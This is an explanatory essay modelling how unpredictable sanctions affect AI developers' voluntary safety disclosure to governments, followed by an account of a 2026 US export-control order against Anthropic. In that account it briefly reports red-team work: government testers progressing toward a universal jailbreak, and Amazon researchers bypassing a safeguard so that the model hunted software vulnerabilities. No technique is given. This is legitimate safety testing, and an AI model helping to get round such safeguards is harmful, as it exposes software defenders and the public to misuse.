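# How unpredictable enforcement affects AI developers' willingness to cooperate on safety

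## Why a government may punish what it invited firms to disclose

Governments that oversee a new technology often depend on what companies choose to tell them. This dependence is strong in artificial intelligence, because the developers of frontier models (general-purpose AI models at or near the most capable of their time) know far more than officials do about what those models can do and where they fail. The United States and the United Kingdom therefore invite developers to submit models for testing and to report safety problems, often without legally requiring it. Both governments can still fine, restrict or ban, so a developer that cooperates may face an unexpected sanction, meaning a penalty or restriction that it could not have predicted from the published terms and past practice. If fear of such sanctions leads firms to disclose less, the result is a chilling effect, a fall in lawful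 or useful conduct caused by fear of punishment. Economists have studied the underlying problem of broken promises since the 1970s, and regulators of pollution, banks and securities have encountered it in practice.

In July 2025, testers at a US government centre examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), they found two previously unknown security flaws that could, in some circumstances, have let a skilled attacker impersonate a user on other websites. The testers told OpenAI at once, and the company fixed the flaws within one business day.

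The episode ended well for everyone, but officials who hold a finding like that could instead publish it, pass it to an agency that can impose fines, or press for the product's withdrawal. If the fault is serious enough, the public may be better off in that instance if they do. A developer deciding whether to open its next model to the same testers has to guess what the officials will do.

### What voluntary review involves

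In a voluntary review, a developer lets a government body examine a model or its safety records without being legally required to. Much of this is pre-deployment testing, in which outsiders test a model before the developer releases it to customers, though the work often continues afterward.

In the United States the testers work at CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Commerce Department's measurement agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026, by which time the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By autumn 2026 the centre had been renamed CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing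 Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists duties that include making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests for risks in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons, but no power to fine a developer or block a release. Other parts of the Commerce Department do have such powers, as the June 2026 export-control order against Anthropic showed.

The British counterpart is AISI, which the UK government launched in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and later renamed the AI Security Institute. In an early account of its methods, the AI Safety Institute (2024) described itself as "not a regulator". It does not certify systems as safe, and it leaves release decisions to developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, point out that AISI has no legal power to compel access to models and relies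 on developers' goodwill, which proved fragile in autumn 2026 when the White House asked American companies to hold back new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them.

Developers give government testers much more than login access. OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of unreleased safeguards, internal policy documents, and versions of its models with some of the guardrails removed. It also let the testers read the reasoning of the monitoring models that watch for misuse. Anthropic gave similar materials to both AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI. Those listed in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) include completely unprotected models, details of Anthropic's safeguard design, and its own records of known vulnerabilities. A developer's written record of its own weaknesses would help a prosecutor as much as it helps a tester who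 needs to know where to look.

In return the developer gets expert testing that it would struggle to buy. When the UK government set up AISI, it argued that only governments can test for some national-security risks, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports in a few months. One attack devised by government testers led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of patching the single vulnerability. The companies published these accounts themselves, on the same day in September 2025, and AISI welcomed them that day in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. All three had an interest in describing a success, but the fixes are specific enough to suggest that the benefit was real.

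Developers also have a political motive to cooperate. OpenAI has argued for federal testing led by CAISI as part of a single national safety regime, and a company that already works with the centre is well placed to make that case. Firms may also cooperate voluntarily to avoid being forced to. Suijs and Wielhouwer (2019), in *Disclosure policy choices under regulatory threat*, modelled two firms that compete for investors' money while a regulator considers imposing a disclosure rule. The threat made the firms reveal more, though mostly just enough to avoid the rule. The model concerns financial reports, and the firms choose how informative their reports will be before they know whether the news is good or bad. Even so, it shows that a government threat can encourage disclosure when it is aimed at firms that stay silent. The problem arises when a government penalises firms for what they have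 disclosed.

### Time inconsistency

*Rules Rather than Discretion* (Kydland and Prescott, 1977), a paper on economic policy, provides the standard explanation for why a sensible government would punish the firms it depends on for information. It describes what economists now call time inconsistency, where a promise that was best to make is no longer best to keep once others have acted on it.

One of their examples concerns a flood plain. Suppose society would be best off with no houses there, and the government announces that it will never build dams or levees to protect the area. If people believed the announcement, they would live elsewhere. But they can foresee that once houses stand on the plain, the government will find it better to pay for levees than to let the houses flood. So they build, and the government pays for the levees. Paying is the right choice once the houses are there,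 but the result is still worse than if the government had been able to commit itself in advance, for instance with a law against building on the plain.

The general argument needs only two periods. The government sets a policy p₁ in the first and p₂ in the second, while private people make decisions x₁ and x₂. Social welfare, S, depends on all four. People choose x₁ before the government sets p₂, but they choose it with an eye to what they expect p₂ to be. Write X₁ and X₂ for the rules by which people's decisions respond to policy. A government that waits until the second period treats x₁ as settled and picks the p₂ that satisfies

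∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂p₂ + ∂S/∂p₂ = 0.

A government that could fix p₂ at the outset would add one more term to the left-hand side, for the effect of the expected policy on people's earlier decisions:

∂X₁/∂p₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁).

The two choices agree only if this extra term is zero, which happens when the early decisions do not respond to the later policy or when changing those decisions does not affect welfare.

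For disclosure, let x₁ be the developer's decision to reveal a fault and p₂ the government's treatment of a developer that has revealed one. The government first promises leniency. The developer then reveals the fault and cannot take the disclosure back. Officials now have evidence they did not have to find themselves, and the promise has already produced all the disclosure it could from that developer on that occasion. Punishment at this stage might deter carelessness elsewhere, protect users or satisfy an angry public, while leniency appears to bring no further benefit. A developer that foresees this keeps quiet at the start. By the condition above, the problem would disappear only if developers disclosed just as much however officials treated them, or if their disclosures were worthless.

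Kydland and Prescott's other example, patents, fits this case more closely than the flood plain does, because patents also involve a promised benefit and a private party who must act first. Once an invention exists, the efficient policy is to let everybody copy it, but few people would recommend that policy because inventors who expected it would have less reason to invent.

Officials may punish what they invited firms to disclose even if they are neither foolish nor dishonest. Kydland and Prescott write that the failure is "not due to myopia"; each official may weigh the whole future and still have no way to make later officials consider how their decisions affect conduct today. The strength of the temptation varies with the finding. Officials had little to gain by punishing OpenAI for flaws that it could repair in a day. They would have more to gain if tests revealed a dangerous ability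 that the developer could not readily remove, and restricting the model might then be the right decision even if it broke a promise. Officials who promise leniency have to take that possibility into account.

The developer needs a credible commitment from the government, which is a promise that others believe because whoever made it cannot break it or would be worse off for doing so. A statute or a binding contract can deter the government from breaking its promise, and sometimes the prospect of dealing with the same firms again can too.

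### How far reputation can hold a promise

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, worked out how much that prospect is worth. Their government dislikes inflation but gains from surprise inflation, which can raise employment and shrink the real value of public debt. Its cost in each period is

(a/2)·i² − b·(i − e),

where i is actual inflation, e is the inflation that people expected, a measures the harm from inflation, and b the average benefit from a surprise.

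If nobody trusts the government, it chooses inflation of b/a, people expect that rate, and the cost is b²/2a without any benefit from surprise. Under a binding rule of zero inflation, the cost is zero. The cost is lowest, at −b²/2a, when people expect zero inflation and the government cheats. The temptation to cheat, measured as the gain over following the rule, is therefore b²/2a.

Against this stands the loss of trust. Barro and Gordon assume that after a broken promise people expect the worst for one period and then trust again. That period costs the government b²/2a, which it discounts by a factor q, smaller than one, because the loss lies in the future. The loss, q·b²/2a, is always smaller than the temptation, so in this version of the model nobody believes a promise of zero inflation. People will believe a weaker promise, to hold inflation at

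(b/a)·(1 − q)/(1 + q).

With q at 0.9 this is about 5 per cent of the level without trust. With q at 0.5 it is a third.

For disclosure, the temptation is whatever officials gain by punishing what developers disclose today, and the loss is the information that developers withhold tomorrow. The result suggests that a government relying on reputation alone can more easily sustain a promise of reduced penalties than a promise of no penalties. Reputation is a weaker constraint when officials expect to leave office soon, which lowers q (the weight they give to the future), or when an emergency raises b (the benefit of breaking the promise). Barro and Gordon give war as an example of an emergency. In a footnote, they add that their mechanism fails if everyone knows which round of dealings will be the last.

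Two features of the model limit what anyone can conclude from it about AI. First, it does not determine how long distrust lasts. Distrust must last for some time, since a government that could restore its reputation instantly would lose nothing by cheating, but many lengths are possible and Barro and Gordon found no satisfactory way to choose among them. How much less a developer discloses after a broken promise, and for how long, is therefore an empirical question. Second, nobody ever breaks a promise in the basic model, because people believe only promises that the government will want to keep. To account for actual losses of trust, Barro and Gordon suppose that people cannot fully tell a government's choices from bad luck. People then withdraw their trust whenever inflation passes some threshold, sometimes even when the government has kept its word. A regulator could lose trust in a similar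 way. A developer that sees a rival punished, without learning why, may conclude that officials broke a promise when they were enforcing a condition the rival had ignored.

### Severity, likelihood and predictability

People who say that harsh enforcement stops firms from disclosing may be referring to the severity, likelihood or predictability of penalties. Severity is the size of the penalty, likelihood is the chance that the firm receives it, and predictability is how well the firm can tell in advance, from the published terms and past practice, which conduct will bring which penalty.

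A penalty's average size and its predictability can vary independently. One authority might fine every developer $1 million for each reported fault of a stated kind. This penalty is entirely predictable, but it may stop developers from reporting. A second authority might fine one reporting developer in ten, chosen at random, $10 million. The average fine per report is the same, but no developer knows whether it will be fined. A third authority might have published nothing and punished nobody so far, so developers cannot tell whether the odds of a fine are one in five or one in a thousand. This authority may turn out to be the most lenient of the three and still be the hardest to plan for.

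Firms are less willing to self-report (to disclose a violation, fault or incident that the authority did not yet know of) when punishment is more likely to follow. A higher chance that officials would discover the fault anyway makes firms more willing, provided that officials treat firms that come forward better than those they catch.

If a firm stops disclosing after an unexpected fine, that may be evidence that it learned fines are larger or more frequent than it thought, or that it learned it cannot rely on the stated terms. Only the last is a problem of broken promises, and smaller fines would not fix it.

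The most obvious source of unpredictability is that firms do not know the terms, or that the terms are too vague to settle a case. In August 2026 the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Firms can infer some of the terms from past practice if they can observe it, but ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISSI had stopped publishing its research.

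Clear terms do not help much if officials can depart from them case by case, which is the discretion Kydland and Prescott warned against. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can still prescribe different responses to different circumstances, as long as policymakers set out the responses beforehand. A developer could plan for even a severe rule, such as "we will restrict any model with the following abilities, whoever reports them."

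Even if one agency means to keep its promise to a developer, another can undo it. Evaluators from across the US government may take part in CAISI's tests, and the centre works with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and with the intelligence agencies. A finding may therefore reach officials who promised the developer nothing. More officials may also gain access to findings after an agreement is in place. In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office (PBS News, *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026).

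Elections have a similar effect. Kydland and Prescott observed that a change of administration alters people's expectations immediately, before the new government has done anything. In CAISI's case the terms also changed. MeriTalk, a government technology news outlet, reported that the centre renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

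Selective targeting is the hardest source of unpredictable enforcement to detect. An authority may punish one firm for conduct it tolerates in others, perhaps because of a political quarrel or to make an example of a prominent firm. Vague terms make this easy to do and hard to prove, since officials can nearly always point to some provision that the firm arguably breached. Its competitors then have to work out whether to protect themselves by disclosing less or by staying on good terms with the government.

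## When disclosing a problem pays: a worked model

A developer that finds a fault in its own model can report it, or keep quiet and hope nobody else finds it. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) modeled this kind of choice. Someone who has broken a rule can report it and pay a known penalty, or risk a larger one if an inspector finds out. Reporting is the better option if the known penalty is no larger than the later penalty multiplied by the probability of facing it. If inspectors catch one violator in five and fine each one they catch $100 million, violators will report themselves for any penalty up to $20 million.

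A government that sets the penalty for self-reported violations at exactly $20 million loses no deterrence. Anyone tempted to break the rule expects to lose $20 million whether or not they report it, so the same people break it as before, but inspectors no longer need to examine those who have reported. Replacing an uncertain penalty with a fixed payment is a further benefit if violators dislike risk.

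In Kaplow and Shavell's model, people who report their own violations know what they will pay. A developer that fears an unexpected sanction lacks that certainty, so disclosing a problem is risky for it, as is staying silent.

### The developer's choice

Suppose a developer has found a fault that would cost r to repair. The government has promised not to punish developers that report, but there is a chance q that officials will withdraw this leniency and impose a sanction that costs the developer S. If the developer hides the fault, officials find it with probability p, and the developer then loses D in penalties and repairs. (The letters have new meanings here and do not carry over from the models of the previous section.) A developer that cares only about its average cost discloses when

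r + qS < pD.

Firms that do not report pay for a clean-up only when the authorities catch them (Innes, 1999, *Remediation and self-reporting in optimal law enforcement*), so the repair cost appears in full on the left but only as part of D on the right.

In this example, which uses invented figures, a fault costs a developer $5 million to repair. The developer thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that officials will impose a $60 million sanction if it reports the fault. Officials find one hidden fault in five, and the penalty for hiding one is $100 million. Disclosure therefore costs 5 + 0.10 × 60 = $11 million on average and silence costs 0.20 × 100 = $20 million, so the developer discloses.

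Now officials punish another developer that had come forward. How far this moves q depends on how much experience the developer's estimate rested on. If the estimate carries the weight of n past cases, one more broken promise changes it to

(nq + 1)/(n + 1).

For an agency with a record worth ten cases, one of them a broken promise, a second broken promise raises q from 0.10 to two in eleven, or about 0.18. For a new agency with a record worth only two cases, a broken promise raises q from 0.10 to 0.40. The developer still reports to the established agency but no longer reports to the new one.

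| Situation | q | p | Cost of disclosing | Cost of silence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the sanction | 0.10 | 0.20 | $11m | $20m | Disclose |
| After it, long record | 0.18 | 0.20 | $15.9m | $20m | Disclose |
| After it, short record | 0.40 | 0.20 | $29m | $20m | Stay silent |
| After it, short record, closer scrutiny | 0.40 | 0.35 | $29m | $35m | Disclose |

With these figures the developer stops reporting once q passes 0.25. One broken promise pushes q past that point if the agency's record is worth fewer than five cases. The agency with a record worth ten cases could break two promises in a row before the developer became indifferent. The new agency could win the developer back by keeping its next two promises, but it can only keep a promise to a developer that discloses. If every developer has stopped reporting, nobody sees any new evidence and the distrust can last indefinitely.

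In the table's last row, the sanction has also made officials more likely to find hidden faults. This could happen if the case brings the agency more inspectors or encourages employees at other companies to report what they know. With p at 0.35, silence costs $35 million and the developer discloses again, even though it trusts the government no more than before. It would do so at any p above 0.29.

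Theory alone therefore does not settle whether an unexpected sanction reduces or increases disclosure. Evans, Gilpatric and Liu (2007) reach a similar result for polluting firms that can report only part of their emissions, in *Regulation with Competing Objectives, Self-Reporting, and Imperfect Monitoring*. A firm in their model reports a smaller share when the charge on reported emissions rises, and a larger share when audits become more likely or the penalty for hidden emissions grows. An unexpected sanction against a cooperative firm can raise both the expected charge on reporting and the fear of audits, which have opposite effects on disclosure.

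The chance that officials will find a fault also varies by developer and by fault. Before the sanction, the developer in the example reports any fault that officials have more than an 11 per cent chance of finding. After the new agency breaks a promise, it reports only those with more than a 29 per cent chance. The lost reports concern faults that officials were unlikely to find themselves, so even a modest fall in the number of reports could mean a large loss of information. Kaplow and Shavell list a low chance of detection among the reasons people fail to report, along with discounts that are too small and ignorance that a rule applies.

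Unreliability also limits how large a penalty a government can charge developers who disclose. A fully trusted government could add a fixed penalty of up to $15 million to the repair cost and still receive the report. With q at 0.10 it could add at most $9 million, and with q at 0.40 it would have to pay the developer $9 million to come forward. An agency that wants to punish carelessness without losing reports therefore has a reason to make its penalties predictable.

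Raising the penalty for concealment can make disclosure less likely. Evans and colleagues cite a model by Kambhu in which higher penalties reduce compliance because firms put more effort into obstructing inspectors. If the penalty in the example doubled to $200 million and the developer responded by hiding its faults so well that p fell to 0.05, silence would cost $10 million on average, less than the $11 million cost of disclosure. The developer would then keep quiet even if no one had broken a promise.

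A developer may also delay its report. ESMT Berlin's *How to make firms disclose environmental violations* (2018) describes a model by Wang, Sun and de Véricourt in which a firm gains a little from each day it waits. Their solution is a reward for reporting, such as a reduced penalty. The reward shrinks daily after each inspection, reaches zero at the next one and then returns to its highest level. A firm that waits loses as much of the reward as it gains from the delay. But the scheme works only if firms believe they will receive the reward when they report.

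### The government's choice

Suppose that punishing a developer that has come forward brings officials a one-off gain G, and that developers then stop disclosing for good. Let V be the yearly value of their cooperation, and let δ, a number below one, be the weight that officials give to next year compared with this year. Breaking the promise costs them δV next year, δ²V the year after, and so on. The sum of these losses is V × δ/(1 − δ), so officials keep their word when

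G < δ/(1 − δ) × V.

Suppose the gain from breaking the promise is $60 million and cooperation is worth $20 million a year. Officials with a δ of 0.9 would lose nine times $20 million, or $180 million, by breaking the promise, so they keep it. If the same officials have an even chance of leaving office each year and do not care what happens after they leave, their δ falls to 0.45, the loss shrinks to about $16 million, and they break the promise. Keeping it would be worthwhile only if they had at least a five-in-six chance of remaining in office each year.

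The assumption that distrust is permanent makes the promise as credible as possible. In Barro and Gordon's model, described in the previous section, trust returns after one period. If developers here trusted the government again after three years, even officials with a δ of 0.9 would lose only about $49 million and would take the $60 million. Distrust would have to last at least four years to deter them. Even permanent distrust would not deter these officials if an emergency raised the gain from punishing above $180 million.

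The value at stake also depends on who learns of the sanction. Officials who break a promise risk losing the whole industry's cooperation if every developer hears about the sanction, but they risk much less if only the punished developer knows.

Officials must carry out their threats as well as keep their promises. *Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) notes that even if every firm disclosed, the regulator would have to pay for the capacity to inspect, since otherwise firms would stop fearing detection. A regulator may be tempted to save the money by skipping the inspections it threatened, which would weaken firms' incentives later. In the developer's formula, skipping inspections lowers p.

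### Choosing not to look

The example so far covers a developer that already knows about its fault. Pfaff and Sanchirico studied the earlier decision whether to search for one. A search produces internal documents and employees who know what it found, and both make it easier for officials to discover any problem the firm leaves unfixed. In their numerical example, officials detect a violation 30 per cent of the time if the firm has investigated and 15 per cent of the time if it has not.

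The developer's decision changes if officials find 20 per cent of the faults it knows about but only 10 per cent of those it has never looked for. An undiscovered fault then costs the developer $10 million on average, while finding and disclosing it costs $11 million. The developer would report a fault it knew about, but it would rather not know, even if the search were free. Searching pays only if q is below about 0.08, compared with 0.25 for reporting a known fault. Fear of sanctions could therefore reduce internal testing well before it reduces reports. The example leaves out developers' other reasons to test, such as protecting their customers.

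Pfaff and Sanchirico propose making fines depend on whether the firm searched for violations, so that searching no longer raises its expected fine. Regulators can seldom observe whether a firm searched, but they do know how they discovered a violation. In the example, 70 per cent of detected firms that searched are found with incriminating documents, against 20 per cent of those that did not. A fine of one and a third times the harm when there are such documents, and eight times the harm when there are none, makes the expected fine equal to the harm for both kinds of firm. (The article prints "one-third" for the lower fine, but the calculation works only with one and a third.) The regulator would be treating an incriminating document as a sign of diligence, which may be hard to defend in public after a serious accident.

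A developer that does search can also repair the fault and tell nobody. If the repair leaves no trace, this costs $5 million in the example, which is less than disclosure costs whenever q is above zero. *Self-Policing in a Targeted Enforcement Regime* (Stafford 2008) describes a model by Friesen in which some firms do this. The fault is repaired, but the public doesn't learn of it. People who learn of a spill can avoid the contaminated water, and developers who learn of a flaw can check their own models for it. The condition r + qS < pD therefore fits best where a developer cannot hide the repair, or would remain liable for what happened before the repair.

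### When disclosure brings heavier duties

A developer can lose by disclosing even if the government keeps every promise. Officials who learn what a firm can do, or where it is weak, may set stricter requirements for it. Economists call this the ratchet effect, after the practice in planned economies of raising a factory's target once it showed it could produce more. Managers who expected the higher target had a reason to produce less than they could.

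In the worked example, disclosure is $9 million cheaper than silence. Suppose that a report also leads to extra testing, which costs the developer $2 million a year from next year onwards. With a δ of 0.9, the present value of that cost is $18 million, which exceeds the $9 million saving, so the developer keeps quiet. The extra testing discourages disclosure even if it is entirely justified and the government announced it in advance.

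Disclosure can also lead to gentler treatment later. In Stafford's model, the regulator inspects a target group of firms more often than a group with good records. When firms expect more lenient enforcement after reporting themselves, they search more for accidental violations, and they repair and disclose more of them. But under some conditions, firms use their reports of accidents to obtain lighter inspection and then break other rules on purpose. A government that rewards disclosure with less scrutiny has to consider the deliberate violations it might miss.

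### A game in which both sides can cheat

*The Regulation Dilemma* (Potoski and Prakash, 2004) treats environmental enforcement as a problem of cooperation between firms and governments. Firms can police themselves or evade the rules, and governments can offer relief or enforce strictly. Both do well if they cooperate, but each has reason to fear that the other will take advantage.

The example becomes such a game if lenient officials also inspect less and so find only 4 per cent of hidden faults. The developer's average costs are then as follows.

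| | Officials are lenient and inspect little | Officials are strict and inspect more |
|---|---|---|
| Developer discloses | $5m | $65m |
| Developer hides the fault | $4m | $20m |

Hiding faults costs the developer less than disclosing them, whatever officials do. Officials do better by being strict in either case, because they gain from punishing a developer that discloses and from inspecting one that hides. So the developer hides its faults and officials search for them, which costs the developer $20 million. If both had cooperated, the developer would have paid $5 million and officials would have learned about the faults.

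Strict officials have a better excuse here than in the earlier model, because leniency really would invite evasion. One remedy is for officials to keep inspecting at the 20 per cent rate while sparing those who report. Hiding would then cost $20 million and disclosing $5 million, so the developer would cooperate. The only remaining problem would be the government's own temptation.

### When enforcement crowds out voluntary disclosure

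Stricter enforcement of a legal duty can reduce what firms disclose voluntarily, even among firms that have nothing to fear from it. *Enforcement and disclosure* (Franke and Simons, 2023) models firms that report to investors. A firm must disclose if its value falls below a threshold, and may disclose if its value is higher. Some firms have no information to give, so investors cannot tell whether a silent firm is hiding bad news. They therefore pay the same price for every silent firm, based on the average value of silent firms.

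Tougher enforcement makes more of the weakest firms comply. The share of informed firms that obey the duty is

1 − 1/(k(1 + m)),

where k is the chance of catching the worst offender and m is the penalty as a multiple of the damage. If the penalty equals the damage, raising k from 0.6 to 0.9 increases the share from 17 to 44 per cent. As these firms leave the silent group, its average value rises and investors think better of silence. Firms of middling quality then gain less by setting themselves apart, and some of them stop disclosing. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Enforcement Affects Disclosure*, a summary by the same two economists, calls this a substitution effect.

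Fewer firms disclose overall, but investors' pricing errors also shrink on average, so less disclosure need not leave the audience worse informed. The model concerns good news for investors. It would apply most naturally to the safety results that AI developers publish to impress customers, and less to confidential reports of faults to a government. In Suijs and Wielhouwer's model, by contrast, the threat of a new duty made firms reveal more, so regulation may affect voluntary disclosure differently before a rule than after it.

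### Predictions that cases can test

If developers infer how officials will act from their record, an unexpected sanction should reduce disclosure most where the agency is new or has handled few cases. It should have little effect where the agency has a long history of leniency. The sanction should also affect other firms that hear about it, provided they think officials would treat them the same way.

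The kinds of problems firms report should change, as well as the number. Reports of faults that officials would probably have found anyway should stay about as common, while reports of obscure faults become rarer. Internal audits and tests should decline first. A researcher who counted only reports could miss the damage, or mistake a shift towards trivial reports for continued cooperation.

Disclosure may rise when a sanction comes with more inspections or better protection for whistleblowers. To separate this effect from the effect of trust, a researcher would need some cases in which officials broke a promise but searched no harder, and others in which they searched harder without breaking one. If disclosure falls in the first group and rises in the second, both parts of the formula affect disclosure.

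We should also be able to tell distrust apart from the ratchet effect and crowding out. Under the ratchet effect, we would expect firms to hold back information when disclosure leads to heavier duties, even where officials have kept every promise. Crowding out should mainly affect what firms publish about their strengths, and it should appear after enforcement becomes stricter against firms that stayed silent.

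Governments can be expected to break promises more often shortly before officials leave office, during emergencies, and when few other firms will find out.

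## The 2026 export-control order against Anthropic

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had released the models three days earlier, after weeks of voluntary testing with US officials. It had no quick way to tell foreign users from American ones, so it shut both models down for everybody. According to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026), Ben Murphy, a fellow at the Institute for Progress, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government.

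The warning is most persuasive if the government punished Anthropic for cooperating. That is harder to establish than the sequence of events suggests, because another company supplied the information that set off the order and Anthropic had been quarrelling with the administration for months.

### Testing before the release

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are one model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, came with classifiers that pass risky requests to a weaker model. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes these classifiers as separate AI systems that detect potential misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to partners in Project Glasswing. Under that programme, in April 2026, Anthropic had given an earlier model of the same class, Mythos Preview, to a small group of organisations that defend important software. It withheld Mythos Preview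 from everyone else because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws.

In the weeks before Fable 5 launched, US officials, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). None found a universal jailbreak, which would let a user work with the model as though it had no safeguards, but AISI made progress towards one in a brief testing window. Anthropic disclosed this in its launch post and added that preventing universal jailbreaks completely is probably impossible.

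A source quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said that Anthropic had also told the government the release date several times and that the government did not object. In a Reuters story carried by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), another person said that the government had approved the release, which is a much stronger claim. Both people were close to Anthropic.

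By then the company and the administration were in two disputes. In one, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused those terms, citing concerns about autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. In February the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a warning to defence contractors about using its products, and Anthropic went to court. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that no American company had received that designation before.

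The other dispute was about who could use Mythos Preview. The White House opposed Anthropic's plan to widen access from roughly 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* summarises a Washington Post account, based on anonymous sources, of Anthropic's consultation with officials. Anthropic showed them a list of 111 organisations it planned to admit, then disclosed that about 50 others already had access. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials believed had ties to China. Anthropic withdrew that company's access, but the officials stayed angry.

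### The executive order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 a week before the launch. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave several agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency would then decide which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". In the same 60 days, the agencies were to work with developers to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". An earlier draft had set the access period at 90 days.

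Section 3(c) of the order states that nothing in section 3 authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. This disclaimer applies only to section 3, so it does not promise that the government would not block a release, although a developer might read it that way. Section 5 leaves every agency's existing legal powers intact, including the Commerce Department's power over exports, and adds that the order gives nobody a right enforceable in court.

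The order contains no safe harbour, a rule that protects a firm from stated penalties if it meets stated conditions. It calls for confidentiality and for limits on how the government uses the access it receives, but leaves the agencies to write those terms. It also leaves open what happens if officials dislike what they find in a review. *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, which Just Security published before the shutdown, noted that the order neither defines a trusted partner nor specifies what should follow the 30 days.

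Anthropic has not publicly claimed that it offered the government the full 30 days. Its statements refer to testing "in the weeks leading up to the launch" and give no number of days. The framework could not have required 30 days, because the agencies had until 1 August to design it. Thirty days before the 9 June launch was 10 May, more than three weeks before the president signed the order. The period would have had to begin even earlier, because under the order it ends at the release to trusted partners, and some customers had tried Fable 5 before 9 June.

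Officials may have had the model for 30 days anyway, but nobody has shown this. In late June Anthropic promised "expanded early access" for future models, which suggests that it had given less than it could have. However, officials complained to reporters mostly about Anthropic's conduct after the release, not about how long they had been able to test. They had apparently made some demands in advance. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites multiple sources who said the government had told Anthropic that the release was the first test case for the order. A developer can hardly comply with a framework that nobody has written, but it can infer from such a statement that officials are watching closely.

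### From Amazon's report to the shutdown

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about a report by Amazon researchers. They had found a way past one of Fable 5's safeguards, and the model had then identified software vulnerabilities that it should have declined to look for. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios. Amazon may not have volunteered the information, since Nolan cites a Politico source who said the government had asked the company for feedback on the new model.

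The two sides give different accounts of Friday. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said that on a 1 p.m. call, officials gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" without further details. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in several calls that the bypass was narrow. In one of them, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him that this was a bad decision.

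The Commerce Department's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. It covered foreign nationals everywhere, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed it, threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for failure to comply. By about 10 p.m., users around the world had lost access.

### How an is-informed letter works

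Export controls usually work through published rules. The Commerce Department lists the goods, software and technology that need a licence for particular destinations or users, and exporters check their sales against the list. The department can also send one company a private letter, called an is-informed letter, telling it that it needs a licence for something the published rules would have let it do without one. Once the company has been told, it breaks the law if it goes ahead without a licence.

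Lawyers regard this kind of letter as routine. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the department has fairly regularly sent such letters to American companies that sell semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about specific customers. The government does not make the letters public, and broader public restrictions often follow them. Secrecy and speed help officials stop a shipment to a suspect buyer, but they also prevent other companies from reading the reasons or learning where the department draws the line.

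Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The export regulations also let the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) inform a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

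The letter also let the Commerce Department act without consulting other departments. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, told Congress in July that nobody had carried out such a review in Anthropic's case and that the law did not require one for is-informed letters, according to S&P Global (2026).

Kessler's answer fits the second legal ground better than the first. Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They pointed out that the 2018 act sets out an interagency process, with public notice, for identifying emerging technologies, and asked whether the department had followed it and, if not, what allowed the department to skip that process. An Anthropic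 customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order, arguing among other things that it exceeded the government's legal powers.

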